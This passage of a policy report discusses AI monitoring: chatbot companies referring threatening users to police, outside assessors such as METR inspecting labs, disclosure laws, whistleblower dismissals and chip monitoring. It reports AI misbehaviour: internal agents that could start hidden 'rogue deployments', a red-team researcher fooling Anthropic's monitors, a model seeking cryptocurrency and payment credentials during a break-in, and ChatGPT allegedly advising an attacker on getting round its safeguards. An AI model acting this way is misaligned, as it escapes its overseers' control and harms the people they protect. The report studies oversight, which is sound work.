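Reporting is worthwhile at both costs if 1 in 500 of these users would attack, and at neither if 1 in 5,000 would. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which rate is closer to the truth. Brian McQuinn, who studies AI and conflict at the University of Regina, told Global News that he wants data on the people companies ban for threatening themselves or others, and on whether anyone followed up in the real world. If the police could check a few years of such bans against later violence, they could begin to fill in the first column.

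### Whether the law should require reports

Canadian privacy law lets a private company disclose personal information if it believes there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law, but at the time of the shooting the law did not require disclosure. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa in February and afterwards wrote that internal review was not enough when public safety was at stake. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to change the law unless OpenAI changed its practices quickly. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still asking federal officials to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be prosecuted for crimes arising from their technology.

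Victims' families are trying to establish in court that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. By November there were 41 lawsuits over the shooting (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

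Comparing OpenAI to a therapist does little to justify searching everyone's conversations, because a therapist knows the patient and sees few enough people to judge each one, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have only text from strangers. The comparison is stronger once a reviewer has read a particular user's messages and concluded that the user is dangerous, as the plaintiffs allege happened. A duty to pass on that conclusion would require no additional scanning.

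Even this narrower duty could give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, if they are liable only for dangers their staff have recognised. McQuinn says social media companies learned this when they cut their safety teams: "If you don't know, then you can't be held responsible." If companies are instead liable for every danger they should have noticed, they have the same reason as the banks to report anything doubtful. A workable law would therefore need a duty to report, a minimum standard of review and some penalty for careless reports.

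Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a lower, compulsory threshold for reporting users to the police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (February), he said that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring a chatbot. He thought OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable", based on what he had heard of its process and high threshold. He wants companies to disclose their standards without a minister having to summon executives to ask about them. If companies refuse, or if their standards don't meet Canadians' needs, he would accept a law requiring transparency or setting a national standard.

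Transparency alone would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because OpenAI's leaders say they applied their own rule. But it would have let outsiders object to the rule before anyone died. OpenAI already scans conversations and bans people for what they write, which weakens Geist's comparison with email. For ChatGPT, the dispute is mostly about what should happen after staff have read a worrying conversation.

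People who broadly share his concern for privacy disagree about the threshold. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, defends "imminent" because a lower standard would stigmatise harmless people, but she accepts that too high a standard would miss real threats and may have done so here. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warns that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots, especially people with mental health problems. Zajko's warning would matter more if a rule sent police thousands of doubtful cases rather than a few hundred.

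Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, suggested a California law as a model for Canada. It requires large AI companies to report potentially catastrophic uses of their systems to the state, but it defines a catastrophe as at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or wounded about 33 people, which is below that threshold, so a law with the same definition would not settle what companies should do about a single dangerous user.

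Dropping "imminent" from the "imminent and credible" threshold seems the most promising change to it. Reviewers would still need evidence that the danger was real, but they would not have to wait until an attack was close. The change would increase mistaken reports by an unknown amount, so it would be sensible to try it for a limited period and count them.

### The arrest in Florida

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Lee County, Florida, wrote to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun in another message. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, a reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, who arrested her at home without incident. She faces a felony charge dated 30 September.

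She told investigators that she used Claude like a diary, and RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* adds that she reportedly denied intending an attack. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment for 2 November, according to Arab48's *محادثة مع "كلود" تنتهي باعتقال امرأة في فلوريدا* (2026).

Anthropic's decision to call the police seems reasonable on the facts reported so far. The message named a target, and the mention of a gun made it more serious. The criminal charge is more troubling. Florida law makes it a crime to transmit a written threat of a mass shooting in any way that lets another person view it. A threat typed to Claude may meet that condition because Anthropic's staff can review it, whereas a threat in a paper diary normally would not. If the prosecution relies on the staff's access, the monitoring will have provided the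 evidence and also met one of the conditions that make the threat a crime.

In that case, a company that reports a user to the police may think it is asking them to check on her, when it is in effect giving them the evidence to convict her even if she never meant to act. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from treating a company's safety reviewers as the audience for a threat. Police could still visit the user and use her messages as evidence that she was planning a real attack.

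### How many reports prove justified

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says its referrals help disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

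At that rate OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, or fewer than one per million users for a chatbot with 900 million users, as in the earlier example. The police could probably handle far more, so their capacity is not yet a good reason for a high threshold. The total does not include how many conversations reviewers read to find those 200 cases, although that reading may cause most of the loss of privacy.

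OpenAI now refers users to the police nearly three times as often as governments ask it for the content of users' accounts. Governments made 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, as well as 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI treats emergency requests cautiously, and disclosed data in response to one of the ten it received in the second half of 2025, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. But no outside body has to agree before OpenAI refers a user to the police on its own initiative.

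Press reports give the outcomes of a few cases from 2026.

| Place and chatbot | What the user allegedly wrote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, ChatGPT, March | That he would kill his ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea to charges including written threats, and eight years' probation |
| Brazil, ChatGPT, over two months | Plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies guilt |
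| San Antonio, Claude, 11 August | Queries about shooting at a nearby elementary school | Arrest on a felony charge |
| San Francisco, Claude, 14 August | A threat against Anthropic's chief executive and a claim to have bought a rifle | No arrest or charge |
| Lee County, Florida, Claude, 26 September | A threat to attack the sheriff's office | Arrest on a felony charge |

The authorities took action against four of the five, but this probably overstates the usual success rate, because a referral that the police dismiss rarely makes the news. Even the guilty plea shows only that the man made the threats, not that he would have carried them out. A fair count would also include people whom a visit or an offer of treatment had stopped, but they don't appear in court records.

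OpenAI cites the Brazilian case as an example of a referral that made a difference. The police released the man on 13 August after holding him for 54 days, so they must have arrested him around 20 June, and the case can't be one of the 200 referrals that OpenAI made from July onwards. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show whether he was writing a story with ChatGPT or whether it had encouraged him. A company that reports someone should normally hand over both sides of the relevant exchange and hold back unrelated conversations.

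Child abuse material leads to far more reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, although OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that this is not a count of users. Known images are much easier to detect than violent intent, so the two totals are poor measures of how common each danger is.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The four most useful figures for judging whether the system works would be the number of conversations that people read, the number they refer to the police, the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger, and the share of those dangers that the police did not already know about. The last figure is D, the extra detection, and only the police can supply it.

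### Changing the chatbot's answers instead

A duty to report users doesn't change what the chatbot tells them. British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thoughts, and it is suing over a defective product as well as the failure to call the police. In its complaint, the province criticises OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which advised ChatGPT to "assume best intentions", and notes that OpenAI added a firm rule against violence only in December 2025. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

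If these allegations are right, the company might have reduced the danger by making ChatGPT's answers safer, without reporting anyone. Safer answers protect people even when reviewers misjudge a user, and they don't require a stranger to read the user's conversations. Some of OpenAI's changes in October follow this approach. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons even if they show no violent intent.

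The limits on answers about past attacks apply whatever the user's purpose, so people with good reasons to ask, such as historians and school safety planners, will get the same restricted answers as a would-be attacker. That seems a smaller burden than a mistaken police visit, especially since they can look elsewhere. Attackers can also look elsewhere, so restricting answers reduces the help a chatbot gives but will not stop someone who is already determined.

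The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behaviour. The commissioner's office first asked OpenAI in February about its practices and its applications' interactions with the attacker, and says the company did not comply. The office opened the investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. By 30 October OpenAI had asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Here a privacy regulator is asking for more disclosure, to find out what the company did with the information it had collected.

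In California, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the attacker's conversations sealed. A federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected that argument on 3 December. She noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The province opposed the sealing, and the RCMP took no position. The judge allowed redactions mainly for practical guidance on explosives and other weapons. The rest of the complaints must enter the public record on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

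The release should let people check both OpenAI's judgement of June 2025 and the chatbot's replies. But it also means that conversations a company stored and reviewed privately can become public through a lawsuit. Users who have done nothing wrong could be exposed in a milder way if their messages became evidence in someone else's case.

### Fraud and covert influence campaigns

Scanning covers more than violence. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Some of the users had posed as a dating agency, law firms or American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Another small group, probably in China, had asked for information about Americans, the locations of federal buildings and help with face-swapping software, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating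 Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Chinese law enforcement was running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. The refusal blocked one request without human involvement, but only a review of the messages could reveal the larger operation, so monitoring was useful here mainly as a source of intelligence.

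There is much less evidence that the bans prevented harm. The operators used ChatGPT alongside other tools, so losing an account may not have hindered them much. Later in 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation with a fake think tank in Latin America and an Iranian one that had already gotten almost 100 articles published under invented names. To estimate the benefit of bans, OpenAI would need to find out what the groups did next, for example whether the scammers' income fell or they moved to another chatbot.

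Mistakes are less harmful when monitoring for organised fraud than when reporting people to the police. A wrongly banned user can appeal or switch to a competitor, whereas a wrongly reported one may spend weeks in jail. Investigators can also look for links between accounts, such as the same script sent to many victims, which innocent people are unlikely to produce by accident. Close monitoring for organised fraud can therefore be worthwhile with weaker evidence that it prevents harm than police reporting would need.

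### Whether people will stop confiding in chatbots

Paquin says that more people are turning to chatbots for mental health support and sensitive discussions. Some of them will have violent thoughts that they never intend to act on. If they believe an honest message could bring the police, they may stop writing about these thoughts, and some may have nobody else to tell. OpenAI gave a related reason for its caution after Tumbler Ridge, warning that excessive enforcement can distress young people and their families.

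This would also weaken the monitoring. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous people a year reveal their plans to a chatbot and the company recognises 90% of them. If publicity about arrests led 30% to keep quiet, the company would recognise 630 people instead of 900. Some would move to a model running on their own computer, where no company could notice them. The loss would be worthwhile only if enough of the others who kept quiet gave up their plans for fear of discovery. Deterring harmless users, who are far more numerous, would bring no such gain.

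Nobody knows how large this effect is, but companies could measure it fairly easily. News of the Florida arrest spread in early October 2026. Anthropic could count how often users in Florida and in other states raised violent or suicidal thoughts in the weeks before and after, using totals that identify nobody. A sharp fall in Florida alone would suggest that the arrest had made people afraid to mention such thoughts. The counts would not show whether those people found help elsewhere, so researchers would also need to survey users, including some who had stopped discussing such thoughts with chatbots.

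## Giving outside assessors and regulators access to company secrets

Most of what the public knows about AI monitoring comes from the companies that do it. Anthropic tested its own monitors on its own models' transcripts, and OpenAI chose which totals to publish about its reports to the police. An outside assessor could check these test results and totals only with access to records that companies normally keep secret.

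### Why companies' own accounts may not be enough

An AI company has reason to present its safety work favourably, since a bad report could drive away customers or delay a product. It can also make honest mistakes. In May 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI models automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

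Preparing for an outside review can help a company detect incidents before the review begins. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR, the assessor.

Public information is a poor substitute for access. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that companies use their most advanced models internally first and may never release some of them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that outsiders can find anomalies using public sources but cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative records are proprietary. For example, they rate the feasibility of detecting a model that copies itself to other computers as low for outsiders but high for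 anyone with a regulator's access.

### What an outsider can be given

| Material | What an assessor can check | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including a version without safeguards | The most dangerous things it can do | Help with weapons or hacking, if someone misuses the access |
| Unedited visible reasoning | Whether the model considered deceiving anyone | Methods that competitors could copy |
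| Transcripts | What agents actually did | Private messages, customers' data and victims' passwords |
| Internal documents and written answers | Whether public claims match the company's own records | Training methods and unreleased products |
| Interviews with staff | What the records leave out, such as why nobody acted on an alert | The identity of employees who criticise the company |
| Searches of training data | Whether training rewarded the misbehaviour | Personal data and expensive datasets |

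To review an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The documents are probably the best evidence of the three, because their writers did not have the assessor in mind. Interviews are easier to steer but can reveal problems that nobody wrote down.

Investigating an incident requires more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and run automated searches of the training data. Ideally, investigators could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

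An assessor also needs to know which model it is testing. A company could submit a cautious version for assessment and sell a more capable one. Giving each version an arbitrary identification number would make this harder without revealing how the model works.

### The four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside assessment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence.

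METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

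METR needed non-public information to reach part of this conclusion. It learned from details of the models' design that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Monitoring their visible reasoning would therefore probably work, which an outsider could not have established by chatting with the public versions. This finding is from early 2026, and AISI's later tests suggest that models now need to write down less.

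A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI model's visible reasoning serves much the same purpose as those notes, so METR thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Updates* describes the weaknesses found at both companies as novel. These findings are some of the best evidence that outsiders add to D, the extra detection, although the companies might have found some of the weaknesses themselves later.

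The terms of the pilot gave the companies a lot of control. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which non-public facts METR could publish. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it, an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required METR to get approval to publish. However, any company could have left without the public finding out before it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

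METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs good relations with the company more than the company needs to be evaluated.

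Companies' right to withdraw silently could bias a series of such reports. If ten companies take part, three receive alarming private reports, and two of those three withdraw, readers see one alarming case in eight instead of three in ten. There is no sign that anyone withdrew from METR's pilot, but readers should be able to tell. An assessor could make withdrawals visible by announcing the participants before the work begins. Some companies might then decline to join, but those that joined could no longer hide a bad result by leaving.

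### Deeper access at Anthropic

Later agreements with Anthropic gave METR more access. In September, Anthropic (2026) announced that METR would independently investigate break-ins by Anthropic's models. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended by mutual consent. By contrast, METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was initially planned to take two days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited METR back twice to examine more data, but METR could not run the main model involved.

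On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can request redactions only of a few categories of material, including customers' data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. No other assessor has this much access, and those with the least still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

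Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have processes that have been examined for decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warned that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His objection is fair if people expect METR to certify the whole company. It matters less if the team thoroughly checks a few important claims, since six people can test a claim about monitoring coverage without reading everything Anthropic produces.

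A report of 5 November shows what deep access can reveal and how much a company may still hide. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR studied unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Some of the evidence was weak. Employees estimated in informal polls and interviews that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but people are often bad at judging this.

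METR disclosed that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR saw no significant bottleneck but can't examine why. The investigation must have started in August, so the October terms may not have governed all of it. Still, the right to publish without approval is worth much less if the company can remove the reasons for a conclusion.

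### The dispute over Anthropic's logs

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, led a letter asking Anthropic for information about the first three break-ins, including the logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August, but in a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He wanted to know, among other things, how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container, and which of Anthropic's systems a compromised model could reach.

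Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. He replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. He also asked whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.

There are good reasons not to publish such logs in full. They can contain victims' passwords and private data, working instructions for an attack, and information about safeguards that could help people get around them. They may also reveal trade secrets, which can be very valuable. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. But they also list less respectable motives for secrecy, such as avoiding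 liability for copyright infringement or hiding the mishandling of data. An outsider who sees only that a company has refused access can't tell which motive is behind it.

Anthropic's disclosure of the fourth incident later in September partly vindicated Casar. The company also answered some of his questions. Mythos 5, for example, had looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for payment companies to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. Anthropic's own tests of its safeguards only partly supported its assurance, and no independent party had yet checked that assurance.

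Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. This suggests that companies can release some logs without releasing all of them. A company can remove passwords from the most important transcript and publish the rest of it, while an assessor reads the complete set of logs and reports whether the published part is representative. Lawmakers could inspect more of the logs in private. A letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to cooperate, but a committee could issue a subpoena.

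### Why the assessor needs secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues argue that an assessor and a company each need protection from the other. Each side wants to keep some information private and requires some information from the other. A privacy problem exists when one side requires information that the other wants to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when this happens in both directions.

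An assessor may need to see inside a model whose design the company wants to protect. The company may also want to know what the assessor is doing with a model that has no safeguards, while the assessor wants to keep its test questions secret. If the assessor uses the model through the company's own service, the company can log every question. Bucknall and colleagues say this concern is one reason outside testers ran OpenAI's o3 model on only a semi-private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not the fully secret one.

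If a model can solve 40 of 100 secret test problems and 30 of the others leak into its training data, its score could rise to 70 without any improvement in its general ability. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company could train the model to refuse the leaked questions, making it look safer than it is. Some tests also contain sensitive information about subjects such as cyberattacks, which could help attackers directly if it leaked.

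Companies also have reason to worry about assessors' security. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy it uses to protect confidential information. An unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on its evaluation can read its output. Staff must not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone could then work out which models it does have. Nevertheless, attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026 and later probed its systems. After an investigation with its security consultants, METR (2026) said it believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

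The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. If five assessors each hold a company's records and each has a 2% yearly chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10% a year. This is a reason to have assessors read records on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic. But a company that controls an assessor's laptop may be able to read its notes and see which employees it talks to. Agreements should bar the company from looking at the assessor's notes and contacts, except to investigate a suspected security breach, and should let the assessor keep its own test questions elsewhere.

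### What the law requires

So far, companies have mostly chosen their own assessors. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its September agreement with METR a day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. Six companies have since signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations. A few laws require some disclosure, but they differ greatly in whether outsiders can check what companies disclose.

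| Law | Start | What large developers must do | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
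| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Document their models, manage serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission may request information and evaluate models |

Under California's law, large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the removals as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the full version for five years. State officials therefore see more than the public does, but they still rely largely on companies' own accounts.

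The definition of a critical incident also leaves gaps. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, so a company could argue that it did not have to report some of them.

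The Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand documents from a company that provides general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. For this, it may request access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion duty is especially useful for transcripts, since it limits how long a second copy of people's private messages exists.

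The law's reach is less clear for models that a company never releases. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the EU and the United States and found that most use "deploy" in a way that could include internal use, while some mention internal use explicitly. A company could still contest the broader reading of "deploy" in court, so lawmakers who want to cover internal models should say so in the text.

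The penalties differ even more than the powers. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, and New York has the same maximum for a first violation. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. If such a company thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, California's maximum penalty would justify spending at most $500,000 to avoid a violation. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may well be a stronger incentive to comply.

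There is little enforcement to judge by yet. New York has opened registration for developers, but its law is not yet in force, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The Commission has had its enforcement powers over these models for only four months. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face break-in foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because that lawsuit followed an incident, it provides little evidence about whether routine inspections would prevent another.

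Developers also do not appear to have published what it costs them to comply with these laws. METR's work gives a rough idea of the cost of serious assessment. METR estimated that the AI it used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's normal prices, and OpenAI covered this cost. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for its whole programme.

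Suppose six resident assessors cost $6 million a year, half of it in company staff time. If there is a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident, and detection would avert half the harm, the assessors would have to raise the detection rate by 60 percentage points to pay for themselves. With a 10% chance, 12 points would be enough. They could plausibly achieve a 12-point increase by finding a whole type of activity that goes unmonitored, as Anthropic's contractor chats did. They would add much less by rereading alerts that company staff had already reviewed.

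### Employees as watchers

Employees often know about a problem before outsiders do. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs before both the Hugging Face break-in and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the company did not act on them in time. If employees can safely report such signs to a regulator, the regulator may be able to act when the company does not.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to any employee who reports through it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove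 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which seems to exclude contractors, such as the 50,000 who worked with Claude, and most engineers. The danger must also reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The Tumbler Ridge attack fell below that threshold, so an OpenAI reviewer who had reported the attacker to the authorities would probably not have met this condition. Other California laws protect employees in general when they report illegal conduct, but dangerous conduct at an AI company may be legal. The EU's whistleblower rules, which now apply to breaches of the AI Act, also protect contractors.

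Companies monitor their staff's communications partly to stop leaks, and with good reason, since an employee could sell a model's weights or a customer's data. METR similarly sends logs from most of its systems to software that looks for unauthorised access. But a company searching for leaked secrets can also find an employee's complaint to a regulator. Even an anonymous reporting channel offers little protection if the company's logs show who opened it and when.

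A company could reduce this problem by excluding messages to regulators and approved assessors from routine leak searches. If it suspected an employee of using these messages to hide theft, someone outside that employee's management chain could decide whether to open them, and the company could keep a record of each search for the assessor to review. This would make some leaks harder to catch, but that seems acceptable because staff who expect their employer to read such messages will not send them.

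### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

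Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

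OpenAI gives a different account. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a spokesperson as saying the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the company's research leaders added that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decision was not about raising concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Their full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company.

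The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breach, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found. They may also have broken a rule, and their dismissal may still have frightened people who had not. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, which suggests the company had not cut off all cooperation, but METR may have done the work before the dismissals.

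SB 53 might not help the researchers much. A private assessor such as METR is not on the law's list of recipients, so sharing information with METR would probably not count as a protected report. Korbak's warnings to his own managers might count if he reasonably believed they concerned a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Lawmakers could partly fix this by expanding the list to include assessors that have a formal agreement with the company.

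OpenAI could let an independent lawyer or assessor read the investigation's evidence in confidence and state publicly whether it supports the dismissals. This would protect any real secrets and help the remaining staff judge what is safe to say. Clearer permission in advance would also help. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Korbak, by contrast, says he still does not know which of his conversations with METR led to his dismissal.

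## Monitoring chips and researchers under an international agreement

METR could work inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and a regulator can compel a company that refuses. If governments agreed to limit AI, nobody could compel them in the same way, and each would suspect the others of cheating. Proposals for such agreements therefore include some of the most intrusive monitoring suggested for AI.

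No such agreement exists yet. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a mild version, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other in advance but could still carry them out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have drafted a much stricter, full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

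### What inspectors can count

Most proposals concentrate on chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm unseen, but a frontier model needs thousands of expensive chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC produces almost all advanced chips and that ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto them.

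Inspectors could collect four main kinds of record. An inventory lists each chip's type, serial number and location. Power readings show roughly how hard the chips are working. Network traffic shows whether many chips are exchanging data fast enough for a large training run, which needs much faster exchange than answering users' questions does. Workload records show which programs ran and on what data. They are the most personal of the four because, at a company like OpenAI, they could include customers' conversations.

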